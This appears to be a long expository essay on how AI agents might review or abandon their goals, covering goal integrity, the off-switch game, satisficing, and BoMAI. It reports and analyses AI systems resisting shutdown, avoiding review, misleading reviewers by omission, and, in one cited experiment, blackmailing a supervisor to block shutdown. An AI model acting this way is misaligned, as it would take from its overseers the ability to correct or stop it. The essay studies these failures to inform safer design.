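The adaptive agent's rule is a rough version of an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated thinking as one more action an agent can take. Their agent always has a default action, such as the next step of its plan. It estimates how much it would gain from each piece of deliberation, subtracts what it would lose through the delay, and deliberates only if the result is positive.

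For a single review, let $p$ be the probability that it changes the decision, $G$ the average gain when it does, and $C$ its cost. A review that changes nothing gains nothing, so it is worthwhile when

$$p\,G > C.$$

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the organisers have called off the party, that finding out would save £100, and that checking costs £1. The expected gain is $0.02 \times 100 = £2$, so the system should check. It is not being too cautious, even though 98 checks out of 100 will change nothing. If the chance were below 1%, the check would not be worth its cost.

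Russell and Wefald's method evaluates each piece of deliberation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This keeps the calculation manageable but can undervalue a review that takes several steps. Suppose the system could learn from the school calendar only that something has changed, and would have to telephone an organiser to find out what. Checking the calendar alone wouldn't change the system's decision, so the method gives that step no value, and the system may never make the call.

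A more serious problem arises when the agent measures the gain by the goal under review. Suppose the system's goal is simply to complete the shopping list, and that abandoning the list would cost it 100 by its own measure. If it would go on shopping whatever it learned, a review can't change its decision and only costs it 1. If learning of a cancellation would make it give up the list, the expected value of a review is

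$$0.02 \times (-100) - 1 = -3.$$

For the organisers, the same review is worth $0.02 \times 100 - 1 = +1$. The system would still expect to lose 2 even if the review took no resources. If better evidence raises the chance of a cancellation to 50%, the review's expected value to the system falls to −51, so the system has most reason to avoid a review when its task is most likely to have become pointless. It would even gain by giving up as much as 2 to prevent the organisers from holding such a review, which is a small instance of Omohundro's argument that advanced systems would protect their goals.

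The rule works when the gain is measured by something that isn't itself under review. An agent can judge a plan by the goal it serves, and an instrumental goal by the larger goal it serves. If the agent ultimately wants to serve the organisers' interests, it can use those interests to judge whether an instruction still makes sense. Bratman's test for people has the same structure, because it measures the benefit of dropping an intention by the person's rational desires, which usually outlast any one intention. A final goal serves no larger goal, so a review of it needs some other standard.

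Designers can also calculate the value of a review by their own measure and require the system to carry it out on that basis. The system then needs no incentive of its own to conduct the review, though it may still have an incentive to answer the questions in whatever way lets it keep pursuing its goal.

### What should start a review

The simplest trigger is a clock. Suppose a task has a probability $h$ of losing its point on any given day, that carrying on afterwards wastes an amount $L$ per day, and that the system reviews the task every $T$ days at a cost of $C$. A change then goes unnoticed for about $T/2$ days on average, so the total cost per day is roughly

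$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{hLT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest when} \quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{hL}}.$$

With $h = 0.02$, $L = £25$ and $C = £1$, the best interval is two days, and reviews and waste together cost about £1 a day. Weekly reviews would raise that total to about £1.89 a day. Cutting the cost of a review to a quarter only halves the best interval. The formula assumes that $h$ is small and constant, which is doubtful for a party, since organisers are more likely to cancel when the weather forecast comes out.

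A system that starts a review when something relevant happens could do much better. If it detected every cancellation immediately and had no false alarms, it would need one £1 review every 50 days on average, which works out at 2p a day plus the cost of watching for news. Cariani argues for triggers of this kind because whether an agent needs to reconsider depends on how it and the world have changed, not only on how much time has passed.

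It is difficult to decide which events should make an agent reconsider. Pollack and Ringuette programmed one version of the Tileworld agent to reconsider when another hole was worth at least a set number of points more than its target. Cariani objects that this rule is too closely tied to the game. An agent could compare the overall desirability of its options instead, but this would take nearly as much computation as deliberating. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in a single respect, one the agent can assess with almost no computation. For the party system, this might be the price of cups.

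Cariani's trigger seems better at detecting opportunities than at detecting that a task has become pointless. Cancelling a party, for example, doesn't present the system with a cheaper cup. The organisers may announce the cancellation only in a letter to parents, or assume somebody else has told the system. Designers who rely on events therefore have reason to schedule occasional reviews as well.

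Reaching a spending limit can also trigger a review. If the system has to pause after spending £150, it can waste at most £30 after the party is cancelled on Wednesday, even if it never learns of the cancellation. But this trigger is unrelated to the purpose of the task, so it would also interrupt the shopping for a party that was going ahead. It works best as a backup for cases the other triggers miss.

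Ordinary software does little to help designers turn a pause into a real review of the goal. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an operating system can limit a running program's resources and end it, but does not represent the program's goal or the value of continuing. Stopping is an event, "never a decision to be weighed". He argues that agents need resource budgets tied to the value of their goals.

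Finally, the system can check in with a person. The organisers know whether the party is still on, and they judge the task by their own purpose, so they don't share the system's incentive to avoid the answer. But their attention is limited, and Foster regards allocating it as one of the main problems in supervising agents. An organiser who has to approve 30 purchases separately may soon approve them without reading.

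The value-of-review rule helps decide when to review, because the gain from a review shrinks once a decision becomes hard to reverse. If the caterer gives refunds until Thursday evening, asking on Thursday afternoon could save the whole payment, while asking on Friday could save almost nothing. One check-in before each expensive and irreversible step would probably be worth more than many at regular intervals.

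### Agents that choose their own goals

Goal reasoning is the study of agents that select and revise their goals as they work. In one design, goal-driven autonomy, the agent compares what it observes with what it expected. If the two differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a new goal in response, and ranks that goal against its existing ones. For example, an agent shopping for a party might notice an unexpected refund from the table hire company. One possible explanation is that the party has been cancelled, so the agent adopts the goal of finding out whether it has and pauses its shopping in the meantime.

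This approach goes further than waiting for a plan to fail, because a surprise can prompt the agent to review its goal even when every purchase has succeeded. But the agent needs expectations about things outside its immediate task, and most shopping systems would have none about tables. It also needs a way to rank the new goal against the old one. If designers supply fixed priorities, the agent is choosing instrumental goals to serve them, much as a Tileworld agent chooses which holes to fill.

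Agents built on language models have an advantage here because they can interpret events that no programmer anticipated. Foster contrasts them with the programs that manage large groups of computers under Kubernetes, which compare a system's actual state with its desired one and apply prewritten corrections. A language-model agent generates its actions as it works, using its goal, observations and memory. Unlike Rosie and Milou, it could read a letter to parents and infer that nobody needs cups any more.

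An agent that can draw that inference may still not draw it unprompted or act on it. Foster lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents, and blames concepts missing from software design more than isolated mistakes. Foster doesn't measure how often agents stop or ask. The runaway consumption in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simulations is only indirect evidence on whether agents would do so, because their models had a target to meet but no purpose that could disappear.

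A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask an agent to shop for a party, then cancel the party halfway through and put the news somewhere the agent would come across it, but not in its instructions. They would then record whether it stopped, asked or kept buying, and how much it spent first. They would also need runs in which the party went ahead, to detect agents that do well on cancelled parties only because they stop at every ambiguous email.

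An agent that quickly concludes its task is over is also easier to deceive. Foster includes behaviour redirected by adversarial content among the recurring failures, and a forged cancellation would be a simple example. If the agent believes every cancellation, anyone who can email it can stop its work, but if it ignores them all, it will keep buying cups for a party that has been cancelled. It could usually find out whether a cancellation is real by asking an organiser through a channel it already trusts, though this would cause a short delay.

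## By what standard a system would judge its own goals

A system cannot judge its final goal by a larger one, so it needs some other standard. Omohundro, Bostrom and Häggström have argued that an agent left to settle this for itself will nearly always keep the final goal it already has.

### The argument for keeping the present goal

Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot would resist a change that made it also want to play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Researchers use the term "goal integrity" for this tendency to protect the present final goal.

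Häggström explains it with a machine that maximises paperclips and has started to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. His argument has three premises:

1. To decide which goal is better, the machine needs a criterion, a specification of what makes one goal better than another.
2. Until the review ends, the machine's goal is still to maximise paperclips, so it asks which of the two goals would lead to more paperclips.
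3. In most situations, a machine that goes on wanting paperclips will make more of them than one that starts to care about ecosystems.

The machine therefore keeps its goal. Greater intelligence would only help it predict the number of paperclips more accurately.

The biologist Lindenfors had asked why a paperclip maximiser could not adopt a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a goal that is worthier by measure $M$, then pursue that one", with $M$ included from the start. A system can therefore move to better goals only if its programming or training has already given it a measure of what is better, and that measure may be wrong.

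Häggström admits that his answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he is defending. One could also attribute any change of goal, even one caused by a programming error, to a deeper goal that was there all along. His answer shows designers where the standard has to come from, but it is not evidence about how real systems behave.

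### Whether the premises hold

It is hard to see how an agent could judge its own goals without a criterion. A hardware fault could change a goal without one, but that would not be a judgement. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that an intelligent agent can have even a logically impossible goal, so logic alone may not make it drop one. If told to disprove a basic rule of logic, the agent would try to prove that classical logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

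The assumption that the agent has only its present goal to judge by is easier to doubt, since it may have several. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent's final goals could include respect for human preferences and well-being. Something that helps with one goal may then hinder the others, so the agent will not necessarily pursue it. Suppose the system shopping for the school party has two goals, to complete its list and to save the organisers' money. If the organisers cancel the party, the goal of saving money gives the system a reason to stop shopping.

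A defender of the argument can reply that several goals with fixed weights amount to one combined goal. If a completed list is worth 10 to the system and each pound saved is worth 1, the system will stop shopping when the remaining items cost more than £10. But it will resist a change to the weights, just as the chess robot resists being switched to checkers. Having several goals makes the system's behaviour more sensible, but it doesn't make its final values easier to revise.

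This reply does not work if the agent has no fixed weights. Simon's job seeker did not know how much salary a better climate was worth, and so had no combined goal to protect. Häggström suspects that people in general are like this, and that they try out different goals and are easily influenced because they lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any. He regards this as confusion and the paperclip maximiser as clear-sighted, but a safety designer might prefer a system with some of that confusion. Armstrong notes that neural networks, like people, are not built around a separate utility function, so it is unclear how closely a trained system would resemble a person or a paperclip maximiser.

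There is also a dispute about whether a rational agent must protect its goal at all. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that it need not. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so it isn't irrational for her to stop. She never fails to do what her goal at the time requires.

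One critic replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Another reader, commenting on the paper, expressed the disagreement as two ways of valuing the future. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_t$ the agent's values at that time and $V_0$ its values now, they are

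$$E\Bigl[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Bigr] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E\Bigl[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Bigr].$$

An agent using the first formula judges the whole future by its present values, so it protects them. Under the second formula, it judges each moment by whatever values it will have then, so it loses nothing when its values change, but it has a reason to give itself very easy goals immediately. If Marian valued the future this way and could choose her values, she would choose to want the wall exactly as it is. The reader knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

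Southan and colleagues claim only that abandoning a goal is not irrational. They accept that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, for instance because its developers built a system that judges the future by its present values. Their argument weakens the claim that every rational agent would protect its goals, but it gives designers little reassurance about any particular system.

Pihlakas argued that an agent that already has all it wants has little reason to resist a new goal, so the premise that keeping a goal serves it best is weaker for such an agent. But the agent also has no reason to seek a new goal, so being satisfied makes it easier to redirect without helping it judge its own goals.

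The argument is strongest, then, for an agent with a definite goal that it has not finished pursuing. If designers want such an agent to revise its goals well, they have to give it a standard for judging them. The four main candidates are a fixed higher purpose, human judgement, a written statement of intended behaviour, and moral truth.

### A fixed higher purpose

Designers could use Häggström's measure $M$ as a design by placing a larger purpose, such as helping the organisers of the party, above the system's goal. At its best, this makes every goal below that purpose open to revision and gives the system its own reason to review those goals honestly.

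However, somebody has to specify the purpose. One can also ask why the system should help the organisers. Perhaps it should because they are trying to give the children a good day, which matters because it contributes to the children's well-being. Each purpose can be judged by the next, but this regress has to stop somewhere, and the system will not review the final purpose.

Higher purposes are also harder to measure. A scale can weigh the food on a family's shelves, but telling whether the family is eating well takes some judgement, and telling whether it is flourishing takes much more. Designers will probably need a proxy for the higher purpose, and an error in that proxy affects every goal below it. If the party system measured help by the number of thank-you messages it received, it might revise the list to include whatever people thank it for. Cross and colleagues' theorem, under which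 one wrongly rated outcome can be enough for catastrophe, also applies to higher purposes.

### Human judgement

Designers could tell the system to do what people want instead of specifying its purpose, leave it unsure what people want, and let it learn from them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a system would let a person switch it off. The system can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the system off.

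Suppose the party system is thinking of hiring a marquee and can't get a refund. It believes there is an 80% chance that the marquee is worth 40 to the organisers, and a 20% chance that it is worth −60 because they would rather hold the party indoors. Switching itself off is worth 0. Hiring the marquee at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times (-60) = 20.$$

If the system asks, and the organisers know what they want, they will approve a good marquee and stop a bad one. Asking is therefore worth $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 0 = 32$. The system prefers to ask, and its incentive to leave the off switch working is the difference of 12. In general, if $U$ is the action's value and the person always chooses correctly, the incentive is

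$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\bigr\}.$$

Here it is the smaller of 32 and 12. It is positive whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad.

But people make mistakes. If the organisers give the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the marquee is good or bad, asking is worth $32(1-e) - 12e = 32 - 44e$. This is more than 20 only if $e$ is below about 27%, and that threshold falls as the system becomes more confident.

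| Estimated chance that the marquee is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking organisers who never err | Error rate above which the system stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 32 | 27% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0% |

A system that is certain will not defer to anyone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a system will disable its off switch if it is certain and the person is only boundedly rational. As the table shows, the system's uncertainty must also be large enough to outweigh the person's mistakes.

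Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a more realistic person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the system's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the system's best guess. The subtracted term is what the system would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The system defers more readily when it is less sure and when the person is better at telling good actions from bad. Sometimes a system should not defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child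 an off switch.

The main objection is that the system may eventually stop asking people, because each answer makes it more confident. If what it has learned is correct, this does little harm, because it ignores people only when they are mistaken about what they want. But its designers may have misdescribed how people's choices reflect their wishes, or left the right answer out of the possibilities it considers. The system could then become certain of something false and stop deferring when people most need to correct it.

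Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) explains MIRI's version of this objection, the problem of fully updated deference. In its joke, an AI built to satisfy human preferences announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is still unsure which colour people prefer, but people need it to be unsure whether anyone wants the paperclips.

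Designers could keep the system permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system with more doubt than its evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a system too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be useful. According to *The Veto Variable*, Milli and colleagues showed that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Any fixed rule of obedience therefore gives up some value when the agent understands people well.

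An agent may not need to doubt its goal in order to defer to people about it. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk and dropping it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but apparently prefers to drop it once his owner has asked. An agent with this kind of preference could accept people's verdict on its goal while remaining sure that they were wrong. Designers would still have to stop it from avoiding the request, as a dog might by learning to stay out of earshot.

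### A written statement of intended behaviour

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A system could review its goals against such a document. The document is available when no person is, it can specify in advance how to settle conflicts between instructions, and outsiders can check the system's behaviour against it. If a review led the party system to hide a cancelled booking from the organisers, anyone could point to the passage on honesty that the system had violated.

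No document covers every case, so the system has to interpret the one it is given, and a system with a strong interest in the answer may interpret it in its own favour. The system also needs a motive to follow the document. Häggström imagines an AI whose only goal is to win at Go, and that learns that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. The AI can agree and still ignore this, because it cares only about Go. Developers hope to supply the missing motive by training their models to act on the published document, but the document then has only as much influence as the training gives it.

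Experiments with much shorter texts show that written instructions can greatly change how models behave, but that the effect depends heavily on wording. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction stated that shutdown took priority over everything else.

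When other researchers, at Google DeepMind, told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion about what to do. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the problem lay with one model. The results are encouraging for written standards, but the researchers could keep rewording a single instruction until it worked. A general AI would encounter conflicts nobody had anticipated, and a mistake might do harm before anyone could reword the document.

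A written standard also does not end the regress of purposes, because developers revise these documents and need a further standard to judge whether a revision is an improvement. In practice, they use their own judgement, which other people may have reason to question.

### Moral truth

The last candidate is to let the system find out by reasoning what is really worth pursuing. This would be the most attractive standard if it worked, because nobody would have to specify the answer and the system could correct its designers' moral mistakes. Müller and Cannon hold that general intelligence includes reflection on goals, and to Häggström they seem to assume something like this standard.

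Häggström argues that this works only if three claims are true, a combination he names the "Moral Realism Tall Order". There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (which he calls moral cognitivism), and any such agent that knows them must be compelled to act on them (which he calls moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three claims. If the first had a 50% chance of being true, and each of the others had a 50% chance given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all three being true would be 12.5%.

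The link from knowledge to motive seems particularly doubtful in a machine. Armstrong observes that nobody expects a cruise missile to refuse to explode because people will die, and asks whether an extremely intelligent missile would be any different. The philosopher Alan Gewirth gave a reason to think it might. He argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue its purposes, must therefore claim a right to them, and must, to be consistent, grant the same right to all other agents. A paperclip maximiser could accept that it needs freedom but deny that it must therefore claim a right to it. It values its own freedom because that leads to more paperclips, and other agents' freedom usually doesn't.

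Armstrong's positive argument for the orthogonality thesis is that denying it has implausible consequences. If the thesis is false, there is some goal that no highly capable agent could have, and even a society with vast resources and a million years would fail to build an agent with that goal. This makes it hard to believe that intelligence always leads to morality. But the argument concerns which agents could exist, and Armstrong accepts that designers may aim for a narrow range of goals. A system that had to learn its final goals might also learn to reason about whether they were good.

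An agent that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might still be unsafe for people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are a poor arrangement for this, so it would destroy them. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests leaving the Milky Way to people and using the other hundred billion or so galaxies to maximise pleasure.

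Even designers who accept moral realism cannot easily tell whether a system has found the moral truth or made a persuasive mistake if they do not know that truth themselves. They would have to test its conclusions against their own moral judgement, the standard that moral truth was supposed to replace.

### How a review can go wrong in operation

A good standard can change a little each time the system applies it. One reader of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* noted that Dan Hendrycks, in a paper on AI risk, does not assume that AIs will preserve their goals, and warns that goal drift can be dangerous. The party system might start with the purpose of helping the organisers, then take this to mean keeping them happy, and later not worrying them. Each step seems reasonable by the standard of the one before, but the system might then decide not to tell the organisers that it has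 overspent.

Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose a system's standard answers a large number of yes-or-no questions, and each review reverses 1% of the answers at random. After 100 reviews, the system will agree with its original standard on only

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1 + 0.98^{100}\bigr) \approx 57\%$$

of the questions, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Comparing each new standard with the original, instead of only with the last one, would reveal the drift. It would also flag real improvements, so a person would have to judge which changes to keep.

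Drift need not be random. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of picturing an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asking where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nearly any goal can be an end point. If moral realism works as its supporters hope, only one can. There may also be a moderate number of end points, or there may be none, in which case the goal never settles. With a moderate number, designers would not need to get the first goal exactly right, but they would need to start the system close enough to a good end point for its reviews to lead there.

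An agent may also avoid a review whose result it expects to dislike. Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Thorstad questions whether the theorem, as a claim about catastrophe, applies to agents whose preferences change when people make a request, but does not challenge most of its assumptions.

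Even an uncertain system that wants to help may have a reason to bypass people. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the system's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a system with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The party system could read the organisers' emails about the marquee instead of asking them. This is harmless if it interprets the emails correctly, but if it doesn't, the organisers have lost their chance to correct it.

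Selecting what reviewers are told can be as effective as avoiding review. A system trying to get the marquee hired could mention the chance of rain and leave out the price. If the organisers then approve whatever it proposes, good or bad, $\pi'$ in the formula for deference is zero and their answer gives no information about the proposal's quality. A system that aimed to help them would have no reason to mislead them this way, but one with another final goal would.

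Thorstad describes a much cruder attempt in a 2025 experiment. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. One contrived scenario cannot show how often this would happen, but in this case the model tried to change the decision of the person judging it without giving him any better reason.

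Goal integrity also offers less protection against outside pressure than one might expect. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the machine refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The machine compares the two outcomes by the number of paperclips and rewrites its goal. It cannot just pretend to, because the captor can read its source code.

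When blackmailed, the machine gives up its final goal by the same reasoning that normally makes it keep that goal. According to Häggström, this holds under both classical theories of rational decision, but apparently not under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. That theory is partly meant to make agents immune to blackmail, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that will predictably refuse.

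Financial pressure, like force, could make a system change its goals. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would accept changes that preserved some of its original goals. An agent that judges everything by its present goal may therefore resist its designers' attempts to improve it, but let a stranger change that goal for a large enough payment.

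People could use this weakness to make a system safer. A paperclip maximiser that expected its programmers to switch it off might agree to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. The programmers would have to insist on a real change to its goal, because the machine would keep a promise only while it believed they could switch it off. They would also need a way to check the change. Anyone who later gained the same power over the machine could make it change its goal again.

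## Whether such a system would be general

A system that settles for good enough results and pauses to reconsider its goals might be safe only because it is no longer a general AI. On one view, a system that stops short or pauses lacks some of the ability that "general" implies. On the opposing view, a system that can't question its own goals isn't general, however many tasks it can do.

### How a satisficer scores on a measure of intelligence

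Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew the common features from many informal definitions of intelligence and concluded that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an environment is anything a computer could simulate that responds to an agent's actions and pays it rewards, up to a total of 1. The rewards stand in for a goal. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

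$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

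IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence score because it does very well in one environment and badly in almost all others. A simple agent that records its actions and rewards, then usually repeats the action that brought the most reward, scores higher, though it would be very bad at chess. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises expected reward, has the highest score. No satisficer can beat it, and most will score lower.

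In a simplified version of one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent earns rewards by alternating between two actions. The first switch earns 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, towards a total of 1. A maximiser that has found the pattern keeps alternating, but a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7 stops after two rewards, when its total reaches 0.75.

The total loss has a limit. Suppose a satisficer gets at least 0.7 wherever AIXI would, and does as well as AIXI everywhere else. Since no environment pays more than 1,

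$$V^{\text{sat}}_{\mu} \;\geq\; \min\bigl(V^{\text{AIXI}}_{\mu},\, 0.7\bigr) \;\geq\; 0.7\, V^{\text{AIXI}}_{\mu}$$

in every environment, so the satisficer's universal intelligence is at least 70% of the highest possible score. A satisficer that lowered its level whenever a search proved difficult would have no such guarantee. But this one falls short in a very different way from Deep Blue. It gives up part of the reward in many environments and still does fairly well in all of them, and breadth of this kind is what most people mean by "general".

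The 70% figure doesn't depend on the weight given to each environment, because the inequality holds in each one separately. This is useful because the weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter's formula also takes every goal as given. If an environment gives a reward of 1 for keeping between 38 and 42 kilograms of food on the shelves and nothing for any other amount, an agent that stops at 40 gets the full reward, and one that buys 900 gets none. Stopping lowers an agent's score only where the reward would have kept rising if the agent had continued.

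### Being able to optimise and doing it

Legg and Hutter define intelligence in words as an ability, but their formula measures only results. They recognise that the two can differ, and give an example in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A sensible player soon learns to say yes every time and is shot, while a player who doesn't notice the pattern might say no and survive. Averaging over many environments removes this kind of luck but not the effect of restraint, because a satisficer deliberately stops wherever it has enough.

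A system can have an ability that it doesn't use. Designers could test for the ability by raising the aspiration level and checking whether the system reaches the new one. The SatisfIA project's agents would probably do well on this test, because they work out the highest total they could achieve before choosing a more moderate one.

This reply works for limits on the target but less well for other limits, which can make a system less able. A quantilizer can't take an action that its trusted source would never propose, and a system with a strict limit on computing time can't solve problems that need more. A system that keeps its full ability also keeps some of the danger, because anyone who changed its aspiration level or decision rule would have a capable maximiser.

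### A general agent with no use for the outside world

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent that is general but limited in a different way, called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the session, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

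BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward in the current session. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is maximising. Taking over the world would therefore gain it nothing. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious, and regard it as an exception to the thesis that agents with almost any goal have reason to seek power.

The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole sessions. The more the agent expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over. It starts with finite uncertainty, so it can only learn a finite amount. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the squares of the hand-over probabilities have a finite expected sum, which means the agent calls on the mentor less and less. They also prove that, for any positive margin, the agent's expected reward falls short of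 the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many sessions. Because this holds for any task the operator rewards, they describe the agent as having human-level general intelligence. They suspect that it would do far better than people, for example by proposing new cancer treatments from data that no human had fully understood.

The sealed room isn't enough to make the agent harmless, because the agent has to learn how its rewards work and might get this wrong. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and the agent might believe that the stored number is what counts. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that would change that number.

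To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during a session. A model's starting weight includes the factor $\beta^{\text{Space}}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and "Space" is the amount of memory the model uses. With $\beta = 0.01$, a model that needs ten more units of memory than another starts with $10^{-20}$ times the other's weight, other things being equal. A model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens uses less memory than one that tracks outside events, so the agent should come to prefer it.

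The safety proof assumes that any accurate model in which outside events matter to the reward needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The evidence for the assumption is thin. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory, but this doesn't test whether a model that includes tampering needs more memory than the true one.

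In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) discuss other weaknesses. The agent has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They think a threat would have little force, because the agent can act outside the room only through the operator, who could leave and do nothing. They have only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before it settles on a harmless model. Nobody could run the agent, because it has to consider an enormous number of possible worlds.

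BoMAI shows that an agent can be general in theory and still have no reason to seek power outside the room. It is weaker support for satisficing, because it maximises its reward in each session and its safety comes from limits on scope and time. Those limits also restrict what it can do for people. It could write the family a shopping list but couldn't do the shopping, and it has no incentive to prepare for a task that continues after the door opens.

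### Whether others could exploit it

Another argument against limited systems is that anything other than a maximiser will make trades that leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with C, a trader can sell it B, then A, then C again, leaving it with what it started with but three pennies poorer. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent would, in some situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

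If this argument worked against every agent except expected-utility maximisers, a satisficer would have to change its behaviour or lose resources, which would make its general ability less useful in practice. However, several of the designs discussed so far do maximise expected utility, including agents with a capped utility function and agents that try to stay close to a set point. The argument gives no reason to think that anyone could exploit these agents.

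An agent with a plain threshold is more vulnerable. Suppose the pantry holds 60 kilograms of food and the agent accepts any offer that leaves it with at least 40. A trader offers 55 kilograms for the 60, then 50 for the 55, and continues until only 40 are left. The agent refuses the next offer, which limits the family's loss to 20 kilograms, though by the agent's own standard nothing has been lost. A simple rule of trading only for something better prevents this.

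Agents that can't compare some of their options face a similar problem. Suppose a job seeker can't rank a prestigious job against one in a pleasant climate, whether the pleasant job pays £41,000 or £40,000. The job seeker might give up the pleasant job at £41,000 for the prestigious one, then give that up for the pleasant job at £40,000, and end up with £1,000 a year less for the same work. Agents can avoid this by remembering the options they have given up and never accepting one that is worse than any of those. The job seeker would then turn down the £40,000 offer and keep the prestigious job, without having to rank the two.

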